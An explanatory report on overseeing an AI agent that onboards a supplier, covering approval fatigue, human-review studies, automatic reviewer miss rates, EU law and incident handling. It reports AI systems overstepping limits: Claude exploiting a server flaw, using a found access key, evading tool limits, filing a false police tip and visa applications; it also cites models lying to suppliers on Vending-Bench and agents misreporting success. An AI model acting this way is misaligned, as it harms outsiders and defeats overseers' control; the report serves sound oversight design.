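A2H's message format has fields for the message type, a one-line summary, the details and the possible answers, but not for the default or the deadline. The agent would have to remember to include both in the text. The company can prevent omissions by making each of the six parts a required field.

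Repeating the main points back also helps in written exchanges. If the clerk only has to click "Approve," the agent can't tell whether she called the supplier or just wanted to clear her inbox. The form could ask which number she called and who confirmed the change, which would give the agent some evidence that she checked. The agent can then repeat its understanding of her answer before acting.

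### Writing about the changed bank details

A careless agent might send the clerk this email on day 12:

> **Subject: Supplier update**
>
> Hi! The onboarding is going well. We have received the registration papers, and the contract is with legal. The supplier has also sent us updated bank details (see the thread below). Can you confirm that everything is okay so that I can proceed?

Everything in it is true, but the clerk can't easily tell that she has to make a decision. "Updated" makes the change sound routine, and "everything" could refer to the papers, the contract or the account. The email doesn't mention that the new details contradict the old ones, or how she could check them. If she answers "Fine with me," the agent may take this as permission to use the new account. The thread below may also contain rival quotes that finance has no reason to see.

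A better message appears as a task in the accounting system:

> **Subject: Please check a supplier's new bank details by the end of day 14**
>
> Please find out whether our new parts supplier has really changed its bank account. I have put its first payment of $20,000 on hold.
>
> On day 4 the supplier gave us an account ending in 2210. At 9:14 this morning, an email from its usual address asked us to use an account at a different bank, ending in 7748. Somebody else may have access to the mailbox. The purchasing manager hasn't heard about a change of bank. I haven't replied to the email or changed any records.
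>
> Please call the supplier on the number in its registration papers, not the one in the email. Then please reply with one of these answers, the number you called and the name of the person you spoke to:
>
> 1. The change is genuine. I will ask the new bank to confirm the account.
> 2. The change is not genuine. I will keep the payment on hold and tell the purchasing manager.
> 3. You need more time. I will keep the payment on hold.
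>
> If I have no answer by the end of day 14, I will ask your deputy. After day 18 the payment will probably be late, but I won't pay without an answer. You can correct the account before the payment, but afterwards we may not get the money back.
>
> Both full account numbers and the email are attached to this task.

This version is much longer, but the clerk can act on the first paragraph and use the rest as needed. It also gives her the evidence on both sides. If the agent wrote only that the address was correct, she might skip the call. The agent should take special care with the phone number, because a forger who changes the account number can just as easily change the phone number in the email's signature.

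The supplier should receive a different message. The agent sends it as a new email to the address in the registration papers:

> **Subject: Your bank details**
>
> We have received a request to change the bank details we hold for you. We check all such requests by phone before acting on them. A colleague from our finance department will call you on a number you have already given us. Please don't send any more bank details by email. Our work on the contract is continuing in the meantime.

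This email contains no account numbers, amounts, internal deadlines or accusations. A supplier that did change banks will know why somebody is calling. If a forger is reading the mailbox, he learns only that the company will check by phone, but even that could help him, since he might quickly write that the office has a new phone number. Finance may therefore prefer to call first, so the agent should let the clerk decide when to send the email.

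The purchasing manager needs only a warning: "Finance is checking a change to the supplier's bank details. If the check runs past day 18, the first payment will probably be late. You don't need to do anything now." The message leaves out the account numbers, which the manager doesn't need. Legal needs a message only if the draft contract quotes the account number. The agent then asks the lawyer to leave that line blank until finance finishes the check.

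## How much human approval catches

A clear message gives the accounts clerk what she needs to check the supplier's new bank details, but she can still answer "genuine" without calling anyone. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic links such prompts to approval fatigue, in which people asked to approve too often stop paying attention to what they are approving.

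The 93% acceptance rate alone doesn't show that users are careless, because it doesn't measure how many of the actions deserved approval. Suppose an agent asks for approval 1,000 times and 70 of the actions are harmful. A careful user rejects those 70 and accepts 93%. A user who rejects 70 actions at random also accepts 93%, but stops only about five of the harmful ones. If only ten actions were harmful, a user who accepted 93% would have rejected at least 60 harmless ones, perhaps because they preferred a different approach. The override rates for hospital alerts are hard to interpret for the same reason.

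To measure how careful the clerk is, the company needs cases where it already knows the answer. The head of finance could mix invented changes of bank details in with the real ones, block any payment to those accounts, and count how many the clerk catches. If she caught 18 of 20, her measured detection rate would be 90%, but with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 70% to 97%. The company also has to count the genuine changes she rejects, because a clerk who rejected every change would catch every forgery too. Response times are weaker evidence. An approval after four seconds can't have included a phone call, but a slow approval doesn't show that she made one, since she may have been away from her desk.

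### Experiments with people who check agents' work

Many companies depend on people to catch agents' mistakes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems, 74% of which relied mainly on human evaluation.

People tend to accept a computer's suggestion even when it is wrong, which researchers call automation bias. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) connects decades of research on this bias to AI agents. It also describes what Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983: the more a machine does, the less practice its supervisor gets, so the supervisor is badly prepared when it fails. For example, a clerk who has only ever approved an agent's entries of suppliers' details may not notice a strange request that a clerk who had entered them by hand for years would recognize.

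*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) measured how often people catch mistakes that nothing draws attention to. Thirty-six people each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the automatic checks in two, and passed them in the other two but had a silent defect. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions. They fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5.

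Most participants did check the code, but often in a way that couldn't have revealed the defect:

| What participants did | Cases out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Made some check beyond the required one | 65 |
| Checked a risk that followed from the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

They fixed the other two defects in different ways, one of them by reading the code. In one task, the agent's program for members' bills ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example couldn't show this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would have, because the balance should then be zero. For the clerk, rereading the supplier's email is like rerunning the example, whereas calling the phone number already on file can produce evidence against the email.

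Skill in the programming language also mattered. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, while experience with AI agents made no clear difference. After participants saw their results from the first three tasks, the share they fixed rose from 28% to 51%, although practice may explain part of this. A visible failure seemed to make people more careful only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure is weak evidence because it comes from only six people.

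The detection rate ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task, so the 39% isn't a general rate. Two-thirds of the tasks contained a defect and participants had nothing else to do, so people may catch a smaller share of errors at work, where errors are rarer and they have other things to do. But one participant said the tasks felt unimportant and that they would have checked more if the stakes had been high.

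Clearer displays of the agent's work have helped less than one might hope. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of a web-browsing agent, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In one task from the first study, the agent had to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the twelve completed attempts were wrong. In six of them, the agent had estimated a child's ticket price that it couldn't find, and only three of the six participants noticed.

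The second study compared three kinds of summary of finished work. Participants recognised 39% of the wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% when shown a text that linked to its evidence, and 65% when shown a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between the three kinds, so the ranking is uncertain. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had looked reasonable.

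For the third study, the researchers built a new display around the requirements and assumptions. Participants found errors somewhat faster with it, but the published figures imply that they recognised 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display. When they missed an error, they were more confident with the new display (4.8 on a seven-point scale) than with the old one (3.6). The supplier agent's account of its sensible steps could reassure the clerk in the same way, which is a reason to put what the agent couldn't establish near the top of the message.

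*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) cautions that most controlled studies in this field use artificial checking tasks. Still, the results suggest that the 90% detection rate assumed earlier for the clerk is optimistic unless she actually makes the call. If she caught only 39% of bad changes, asking her about a €40,000 invoice would still save €468 on average, at a cost of €75. The remaining expected loss would be €732, compared with €120 at a 90% detection rate.

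### What happened when developers' output doubled

People who check carefully in an experiment may have less time for it at work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer had set a target for each engineer to use AI to double the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) they got merged into the company's code within a year. By April 2026, pull requests per active developer had risen from about 21 a month to 44. The company's total had grown to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle.

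| | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests, with early 2025 as 100 | 100 | 310 |
| Share that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share that a person reviewed with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |

By these figures, the number of pull requests that no person reviewed grew about ninefold, from 11 to 99 on this scale. The number with a written comment also rose, from 39 to about 65, so people did more detailed reviewing in total. But the typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment doubled.

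Despite the skipped reviews, the share of code changes that developers later reversed did not rise. Perhaps many of those reviews had never caught much, or the AI tools caught enough. He and colleagues point out that the reversal rate misses many defects, failures in use and code that becomes hard to maintain, so a steady rate rules out only a sudden collapse in quality. The study also covers a single company that was unusually keen on AI. Skipping review is riskier for payments to suppliers, because they are harder to reverse than code changes.

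### How many agents one person can supervise

The load on a supervisor depends on how long each agent can work alone and how long each check takes. If an agent works alone for 45 minutes and then needs a person for 5, it takes up 5 of every 50 minutes of that person's time. One person can therefore supervise at most ten such agents:

(time alone + time per check) ÷ time per check = (45 + 5) ÷ 5 = 10

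With 20-minute checks the result is 3.25, so the limit falls to three agents.

These limits assume that the agents need attention one after another, with no overlaps or gaps. In practice, two may finish together, while at other times nobody needs anything, and the person can't use that idle time to do later checks in advance. In a standard queueing model, where both times vary randomly around their averages, each of the ten agents waits about 10 minutes per check for its turn. The person is busy only 83% of the time, and the ten agents do about as much work as eight that never had to wait. To keep the average wait below five minutes, the company could run at most seven agents. Queues get longer if many agents need help at once, for instance because the payment system has failed for all of them.

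Switching between agents also takes time. If the supervisor needs five minutes to recall what each agent was doing, a five-minute check takes ten, and the limit drops from ten to five. If the supervisor can also spend only a quarter of the day on this work, the limit drops to one.

The formula also makes hurried checks look attractive. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. They spent part of the extra time making the repair. But if those were the times for each check, a supervisor could handle five agents at the slower pace and eight at the faster one. A company that counts only how many agents each person supervises would choose the faster pace.

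Two agents that are right about equally often can need different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach a reliability target of 76%, one needed people to review 39.2% of its cases and the other 29.6%. The second system probably needed less review because it gave better signals about which cases were doubtful. A company should therefore measure how much review an agent needs as well as how often it is right.

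### Automatic reviewers

A second model can also reduce the load by approving some of the agent's actions. Claude Code's auto mode lets the agent read files and edit files within the project without review, because reading changes nothing and edits are easy to inspect later. The second model judges riskier actions, such as running commands or contacting outside services, before they happen.

The reviewing model sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, because these might lead it to a bad decision. It judges whether the user authorised the action, a stricter test than whether the action would help. For example, a user who asks the agent to clean up old branches (separate lines of work on the code) may mean only the copies on their own computer, so auto mode blocks the agent from deleting the shared ones.

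A quick first stage decides whether an action looks suspicious, and a slower second stage reconsiders the suspicious ones. Anthropic tested the system on three sets of actions:

| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 actions from employees' ordinary work | Blocked 8.5% of harmless actions | Blocked 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Missed 6.6% | Missed 17% |
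| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Missed 1.8% | Missed 5.7% |

The second stage removes most needless blocks but lets more bad actions through. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

The reviewer missed nine of the 52 actions, or 17%. If the 52 were a random sample, the true miss rate would probably be between 9% and 30%. But they came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards, so the set leaves out any overreach that nobody noticed. Anthropic also used this set to tune the first stage, which could make the results look better than they would on new cases. The test therefore shows that the reviewer stops most overreach of the kind Anthropic's staff noticed, but another company can't use it to reliably estimate its own miss rate.

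The test can't show whether auto mode is better than a person either, because Anthropic hasn't published how many of the same 52 actions people would catch. The 39% from the programming experiment isn't a fair comparison, since a subtle defect in working code is harder to spot than an unwanted deletion. Anthropic calls auto mode a substantial improvement for users who had switched off all permission prompts, but arguably worse for those who check every action carefully. It doesn't recommend auto mode as a replacement for careful human review where the stakes are high.

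An automatic reviewer could still make human review more useful by reducing the number of prompts. Suppose agents take 10,000 harmless actions and 12 harmful ones. At Anthropic's rates, the reviewer would block about 40 harmless actions and ten harmful ones. If it sent all 50 to a person, one in five would deserve a refusal, compared with about one in 830 if the person had to approve everything. The person would have much more reason to pay attention, but two harmful actions would go ahead without human review.

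Most blocked actions never reach a person, because Claude Code tells the agent why it blocked the action, and the agent looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in total, Claude Code stops the agent and asks the user.

The code editor Cursor has a similar feature called Auto-review. Its reviewing model can open files before it decides, because the safety of a command that runs a program depends on what the program contains. Gomes and McPeak give the vendor's own figures in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*. The reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it sees, and about 7% of chats include at least one interruption. At some large customers, about 40% of actions had previously been blocked.

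The figures for chats and actions measure different things, so they don't show how much interruptions fell. They also leave out how many dangerous actions the reviewer lets through, the number that matters most for safety. Gomes and McPeak describe tests on 6,122 labelled examples from the company's own work and on artificial dangerous cases, but they give no miss rate for either.

Both products mostly judge one action at a time, whereas OpenAI's monitor reviews whole runs. In the supplier run, an automatic reviewer could confirm that finance had approved a payment, but it couldn't tell from the records whether the clerk had made her phone call or whether the person who answered worked for the supplier.

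### Approving every action or supervising the run

People disagree about whether someone should approve every consequential action or supervise the agent and step in when necessary. Approval comes before any harm, which matters when the action is irreversible. It works even if nobody is watching the agent, and it leaves a record of who was responsible.

The purchasing manager would have too many approvals to consider each one carefully. If the manager spent 15 minutes on each of the 60 consequential steps, one supplier run would take 15 hours of review. Twenty simultaneous runs would take 300 hours, but working eight hours a day for 21 days, weekends included, provides only 168. The manager would have to approve faster, and at some point would barely review the steps at all. The company's records would still name someone as responsible for each decision, even though nobody had really considered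 it.

Supervision lets the manager spend that time on whatever looks wrong and on the run as a whole. Experienced Claude Code users move toward supervision, approving fewer individual actions and interrupting more often. But the supervisor has to notice the problem in time. Mitchell and colleagues argue that people lose track of a system that rarely needs their input, and that agents produce more text than anyone can follow. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, warn that people may lack effective control even when they have a button for taking over. They recommend letting an agent do more only where evidence shows that people can detect its failures and recover from them safely.

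Whether approval or supervision is better depends on the action. Supervision is enough for collecting the supplier's papers, because someone will notice a missing form before it does any damage. The contract, a change of bank details and the first payment need approval, because a supervisor could notice an error too late. The manufacturer can have an automatic reviewer check the remaining actions. For the few actions that need approval, the manufacturer should require evidence, such as the number the clerk called, because the experiments suggest that a request to "check carefully" could lead to a lot of checking that catches few errors.

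Mitchell and colleagues propose further measures, including deliberate pauses before important decisions, training to recognise fatigue, rotating reviewers, and ways for reviewers to keep their skills up. For example, two clerks could take turns checking the agent's requests, and each could occasionally set up a new supplier without the agent. These proposals are based on research into other kinds of automation, so a company would still have to measure whether they helped its clerks catch more errors.

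### What EU law requires

*Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use, but its general requirements don't include approving every action. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people overseeing a system must be able to interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also remain aware of automation bias.

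*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) explains that the stop has to leave the system in a safe state. If this rule applied to the supplier agent and the company stopped it during a payment, the company would have to be able to find out whether the money had been sent. Mitchell and colleagues object that such rules barely address whether overseers can realistically do what is required of them at each decision.

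Article 14 doesn't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the timetable. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the requirements for high-risk systems will apply from December 2, 2027 in areas such as recruitment, credit checks and education, and from August 2, 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices, toys and lifts. A system already in use before the relevant date generally must meet them only if its design changes significantly afterwards.

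An agent that brings on parts suppliers probably isn't high-risk under these rules, because purchasing isn't among the areas Legal 500 lists. Mona, the agent at the Stockholm café, might be high-risk because it interviewed job applicants and decided whom to hire.

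## Dealing with outsiders and reporting mistakes

The purchasing manager and the accounts clerk work for the company that set up the agent, so they can look up its instructions or have someone stop it. The supplier's sales staff can do neither. They never agreed to deal with an agent, and they see only the messages it sends them. Some outsiders don't even get a message. If the agent reported the supplier to a credit agency as a suspected fraud, the supplier might find out only when another customer turned it down.

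Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, Claude should treat an outsider's instructions only as information, but should still be honest and considerate towards the other side in a negotiation. For a company, this mostly applies to what its agent tells people about itself, how often it writes to them, and what it promises.

### What the first message should contain

On day 1 the supplier agent could introduce itself like this:

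> I am an AI agent working for the purchasing department of the company named below. I can collect your registration papers, answer questions and discuss drafts of the contract. I can't sign anything or agree to final terms. If you would rather deal with a person or think I have made a mistake, please call our purchasing manager through the company's main number.

A salesperson who takes the agent for a human buyer may read "that should be fine" as a considered promise, or assume that the buyer remembers last week's phone call. The agent should name its company so that the supplier can check the message. For the same reason, it shouldn't sign as the purchasing manager, who may never have seen the email. A forger can also claim to be a company's AI agent, so the supplier should look up that company's main number itself.

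The contact has to be a person who can look into the run and stop it. At the Stockholm café, the agent that caused the problems also answered customers' phone calls.

Disclosure has drawbacks. Some people are less willing to answer an agent, and others may try to manipulate it with hidden instructions once they know what it is. Naming a manager also makes that person easier to impersonate, so the message gives a main number and a role instead. But any benefit an agent gets from hiding that it is an AI depends on the supplier believing otherwise.

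### Reminders and promises

People get tired of chasing a missing form, but an agent can send a reminder every day at almost no cost. Suppose each reminder costs the manufacturer one cent and has a 1% chance of producing a form worth €20. A reminder is then worth 20 cents on average, so an agent counting only the manufacturer's costs would keep sending them. If each reminder also takes €5 of the supplier's time, the agent should stop once the chance of success falls below about 25%.

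A simple limit will usually do, such as two reminders, three working days apart, before the purchasing manager decides whether to call. The harness should count messages per recipient, not per run. If the manufacturer has twenty supplier runs that need something from the same bank, a first request and two reminders from each would add up to 60 messages. The deployer should also set a standing rule that the agent sends no more reminders to anyone who asks it to stop, even though outsiders can't otherwise give it orders.

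Promises are harder to limit because an email can create an obligation without a signature. In many legal systems, the rule of apparent authority means a company can be held to a promise made by someone it has allowed to appear authorised, even if it had privately limited that person's powers. The supplier can't see the agent's scope of autonomy, so if the agent writes "we will take 5,000 parts," the supplier may start buying steel. The agent should label its terms as proposals, and the harness should hold any message that accepts a price, quantity or date until someone authorised to make that commitment has read it.

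### Article 50 and the Air Canada ruling

In the European Union, telling people that they are dealing with an AI is often a legal duty. Article 50 of the AI Act, which has applied since August 2, 2026, requires providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people are told this by the start of the first interaction, unless it would be obvious to a reasonably attentive person. Providers must also mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a form that software can detect, with some exceptions. Systems already on the market before August 2 had until December 2, 2026 to add this marking. Fines for breaches can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower cap for small companies.

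The duty to inform people falls on the provider, often the company that sold the agent. A manufacturer that has an agent built and puts it into service under its own name can also be a provider. Article 50 doesn't require the agent to name the company it works for or a person to call, so the message to the supplier goes beyond what the article requires.

The best-known ruling on what a company's AI tells a customer is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in February 2024. Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares after his grandmother died. It told him he could buy a ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. But according to a page linked from that answer, the airline didn't accept claims after travel, and it refused to pay.

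Air Canada argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this, holding that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and that Moffatt had no reason to trust one part of the site more than another. He received C$812.02, including interest and fees. The tribunal based its decision on negligent misrepresentation, meaning careless false information that someone reasonably relied on, so it didn't have to decide whether a chatbot can make a contract. Its decisions also don't bind other courts. Still, a company has little reason to expect that blaming its agent will protect it from liability.

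Singapore's Court of Appeal considered contracts between computer programs in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). After a fault at a currency exchange, a trading program sold the cryptocurrency ether at about 250 times its market price. The exchange cancelled the trades, and the court held that this was a breach of contract. To decide whether the seller had knowingly exploited a mistake, the majority looked at what its programmer knew when he wrote the program. That test is hard to apply to an agent that composes its own offers, because nobody had a particular offer in mind beforehand. If the supplier agent offered a $2 part for $20, the manufacturer might well have to argue about whether the supplier had noticed the error.

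### Anthropic's October 2026 report

On October 9, 2026, Anthropic described several ways in which Claude had imposed on outsiders during tests and internal use. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four categories. The examples come from a Korean summary, Park (2026), in *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한 모델 행동 보고서*:

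| What Claude did | Example |
|---|---|
| Ran commands on a server through a software flaw | It copied the code of a tool on a university's server, then used a flaw to run its own calculation there |
| Submitted a sensitive form on a real website | It sent a made-up tip to the police about an unsolved murder |
| Reached data behind an access key or a fee | It found a key in the settings file of a local government's map site and requested the data directly |
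| Got around limits in its own web tool | It used free link-shortening services when the tool restricted the length of web addresses |

Most of these cases are what Anthropic calls "persistence," in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't finish a task as given. The tasks Park describes were ordinary jobs unrelated to hacking, such as searching the web, analysing data and filling in forms.

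The police tip came from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that was inventing example tasks and performing them on randomly selected web pages. At 11:27 p.m. on July 18, it filled in a form on PhillyUnsolvedMurders, a Philadelphia police site. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes the tip, which began "I may have information regarding this case," described seeing someone in the area who matched "the description," and asked the police to get in touch. But the police had no way to reply, because the model had left the name and contact fields empty, according to Ghaffary's *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*.

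The model's instructions forbade it to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but they didn't forbid submitting forms. Unlike a list of prohibitions, a list of permitted actions also blocks whatever its author overlooked. The supplier agent may write only to the supplier, its bank and named staff, so that limit, if properly enforced, would also stop it from sending a form to the police.

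Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28 and stopped the automated testing process, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*. The company told the police on October 7. The police found that the site had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to investigators, and they saw no sign that anyone had broken into their systems. But they called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable" and pointed out that unsolved cases involve real victims and grieving families.

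Anthropic considers the real-world impact of all these cases minimal. That seems right for the tip, but only because it went to spam, for reasons officials didn't explain. Otherwise, detectives might have spent time looking for a witness who didn't exist, or for the person that witness supposedly saw.

That week, Anthropic also notified the State Department that a test model had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website, one in May and 19 in August (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*). The department processed none of them.

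Anthropic is changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. It has also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations until it has confirmed that its security and monitoring measures are in place (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*). The drawback is that tests of web research are hard to simulate offline, and their results are comparable with other companies' only if everyone runs them on the real internet. Anthropic thinks clearer task limits might have prevented some of the failures, but it acknowledges that people give agents vague tasks every day, so it doesn't rely on better instructions alone.

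### What an earlier notice would have required

The police learned of the tip 81 days after the model sent it. Anthropic didn't discover the tip for 72 days, and the police were notified nine days after that. If Anthropic had called the police the day after discovering the tip, they still wouldn't have known until September 29. If it had discovered the tip the night it was sent and then taken nine days to call, they would have known by July 27. Faster detection would have shortened the delay far more than faster notification.

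The record of the tip existed all along, but nobody had looked for it. According to its Frontier Red Team, Anthropic began a large review of its records on July 23, only five days after the tip. It started with cybersecurity tests that should have had no internet access, and only later turned to tests that were meant to be online. The scale also made the review difficult, as The Next Web reports that Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts.

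Searching for broken rules might not have found the tip, because the instructions allowed the model to fill in forms. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a newer monitor that can block an action before it happens, end the task and alert a person. It looks for models that aggressively probe or try to escape a test environment, or that unexpectedly gain internet access. Filling in a form on a permitted website is none of these, so this monitor would probably have missed the tip too.

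A simpler measure is to keep a separate list of everything an agent sends to outsiders, with the recipient and the time, and have someone read it every day. In the supplier run, that list would be short. A company with millions of runs would need software to pick out messages to sensitive recipients, such as police forces, courts, banks and hospitals, and hold them until a person approves them.

Outsiders may not notice an agent's mistake, so waiting for them to complain is no substitute for reporting it. The police didn't notice the tip. Fortune (2026) reports that three organisations whose systems Claude had broken into during earlier cybersecurity tests hadn't noticed until Anthropic told them, and that Anthropic was still trying to reach one of them. But the operator of a link-shortening service did notice Claude using it, and reported this to Anthropic. Outsiders can report problems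 more easily when the agent identifies itself and gives a contact, which the tip with empty name fields didn't do.

The remaining nine days depend on who may send the notice. Somebody needs the authority to call an affected organisation before the investigation is finished, and the first call can be short. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, who compared such incidents to an aircraft on a test flight falling on people who weren't passengers. Affected organisations shouldn't have to wait for the full incident report.

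### When a payment goes to the wrong account

Suppose the accounts clerk approved the supplier's new bank details without calling anyone. The account belonged to a forger, who had opened it under a name so close to the supplier's that the bank confirmed the match. The agent paid $20,000 on day 21. On the morning of day 22, the supplier asks where its money is.

| Step | What happens | Who does it | When |
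|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the alarm | The agent tells the purchasing manager and finance, and takes no further action | Agent | At once |
| Stop | Finance asks its bank to recall the payment while IT stops the run, its sub-agents and anything queued | Finance and IT | Within minutes |
| Preserve the record | IT copies the logs, the emails, the approval and the agent's settings to a place the agent can't change | IT | Within the hour |
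| Find who was affected | Finance searches all runs for the forger's account and for other unchecked changes of bank details | Finance | Same day |
| Tell them | The purchasing manager phones the supplier on the number in its registration papers | Purchasing manager | Same day, without waiting for the search to finish |
| Correct or compensate | Finance pays the supplier and settles any costs of the delay | Finance and legal | Within days |
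| Report to the deployer | The company's management learns what happened, why the checks missed it and what has to change | Purchasing manager | First notice the same day, full account later |

Stopping the agent's program doesn't stop everything it has started. An email may still be queued, a sub-agent may be running on another machine, and the payment system may hold a second transfer for next week. IT should therefore both stop the program and revoke the agent's credentials in every system, then check each system for queued work. Nobody should restart the run from an old checkpoint, because the restored agent might repeat a payment it had already made.

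IT also has to switch off the automatic deletion of finished tasks. Useful evidence includes what the agent read, which tools it used and what reasoning it wrote down. The agent's own summary isn't enough, because agents often report success after a mistake. Finance should therefore compare the agent's log with the bank's records.

The mistake may affect people who have never heard of the manufacturer. If a mistyped digit had caused it, the money might have reached an innocent account holder, and finance would ask the bank to arrange its return. With a forger involved, the supplier's other customers may also be at risk, because the forger may still be reading the supplier's email. The supplier needs to hear about this immediately by phone, since the forger could intercept an email.

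On the phone, the manager can stick to what is certain: the manufacturer sent the money to another account on day 21, after receiving an emailed request from the supplier's address, and finance is trying to get it back. The manager should give the name of someone who will answer questions and say when to expect more news. The call doesn't have to settle who was at fault. Legal may prefer to wait until it knows, but each hour of waiting gives the forger time to write to someone else.

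The manufacturer will usually still owe the supplier its $20,000. If the bank recovers nothing, the manufacturer will have paid $40,000 for a $20,000 bill. It might argue that the supplier should bear part of the loss for failing to protect its mailbox, but the outcome would depend on the contract and local law. The agent can't send the second payment, because its scope allowed only one. A compensating action can't always restore the earlier position, as with the results that OpenAI's model posted on GitHub.

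### Statutory incident reports

None of this depends on a legal duty to report AI incidents, and few such duties would apply to the manufacturer. California's SB 53, for example, requires developers of the most powerful AI models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days of discovery, or to alert an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. One such incident would be losing control of a model, with death or injury as a result. A misdirected payment doesn't qualify, and the Philadelphia tip probably didn't either.

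After Anthropic's disclosures, the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a new unit that oversees AI, told AI companies to disclose incidents involving their models immediately and to repair the harm. It called this "not optional," but Curi and colleagues point out that its statement named no penalties or means of enforcement. The unit also addressed the statement to companies that develop AI, not to a manufacturer that uses an agent to buy parts.

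Other laws may still require the manufacturer to report what its agent did. If the agent had sent an employee's personal data to the forger, EU data protection law would generally give the manufacturer 72 hours from learning of the breach to notify the data protection authority, unless the breach was unlikely to put the employee at risk. If the risk was high, the manufacturer would normally have to tell the employee too. The purchasing manager would still have to call the supplier, which wouldn't learn from a report to the authority that somebody was reading its mail.

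## Testing a workflow and widening what it may do alone

The run that paid the forger would have passed a test that checked only the final result. By the evening of day 21, the manufacturer had a signed contract, a new supplier in its accounting system, and a first payment that finance had approved. The test would not have detected that the clerk never made the phone call.

### What the final result leaves out

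An agent can also reach a good result by treating outsiders badly. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a test that scores models on how much money they have after running a simulated vending machine business. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol averaged $14,428, the second-best result at the time, but it also lied to suppliers and kept goods it had never been charged for. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 told a new supplier that it was paying $1.00 per soda when it was paying $1.35. The supplier matched the invented price, which improved the model's score.

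The recorded status can be wrong too. In *The Agent Board*, Hunt, Nguyen and Gill (2026) looked at 16 jobs that one agent at their company, Corvic, had handed to other agents. Three failed, but the system recorded them as "done" because it marked a job that way whenever the agent working on it stopped. Sixteen jobs are too few to estimate a failure rate, but the fault would affect any job that ended early.

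A test of the supplier run should check the final result and every action that changes a record or reaches a person. Counting correct steps isn't enough, because most steps hardly matter. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* gives an example of a run with 98 actions, only two of which changed anything outside the run. One renamed an account, and the other sent a message to the wrong person.

### Benchmarks with other parties and changing facts

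Several public benchmarks cover part of what the supplier agent has to do. In *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), the user can act as well as talk. The agent works for a phone company, and a second model plays a customer whose phone has stopped working. The agent can turn on roaming, but only the customer can switch off airplane mode, so the agent has to explain what to do. The supplier agent is in a similar position when it knows which form is missing but only the supplier can send it.

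GPT-4.1 solved 34% of these tasks, o4-mini 42% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 49%. Models did about 20 percentage points worse when they had to guide the customer than when they controlled both sides. These models date from early 2025, so the gap is now more informative than the scores. The benchmark has only one customer, who answers immediately, and it scores the phone tasks only on the final state. A typical task takes about ten turns, according to a slide from a conference run by AI Engineer (2026).

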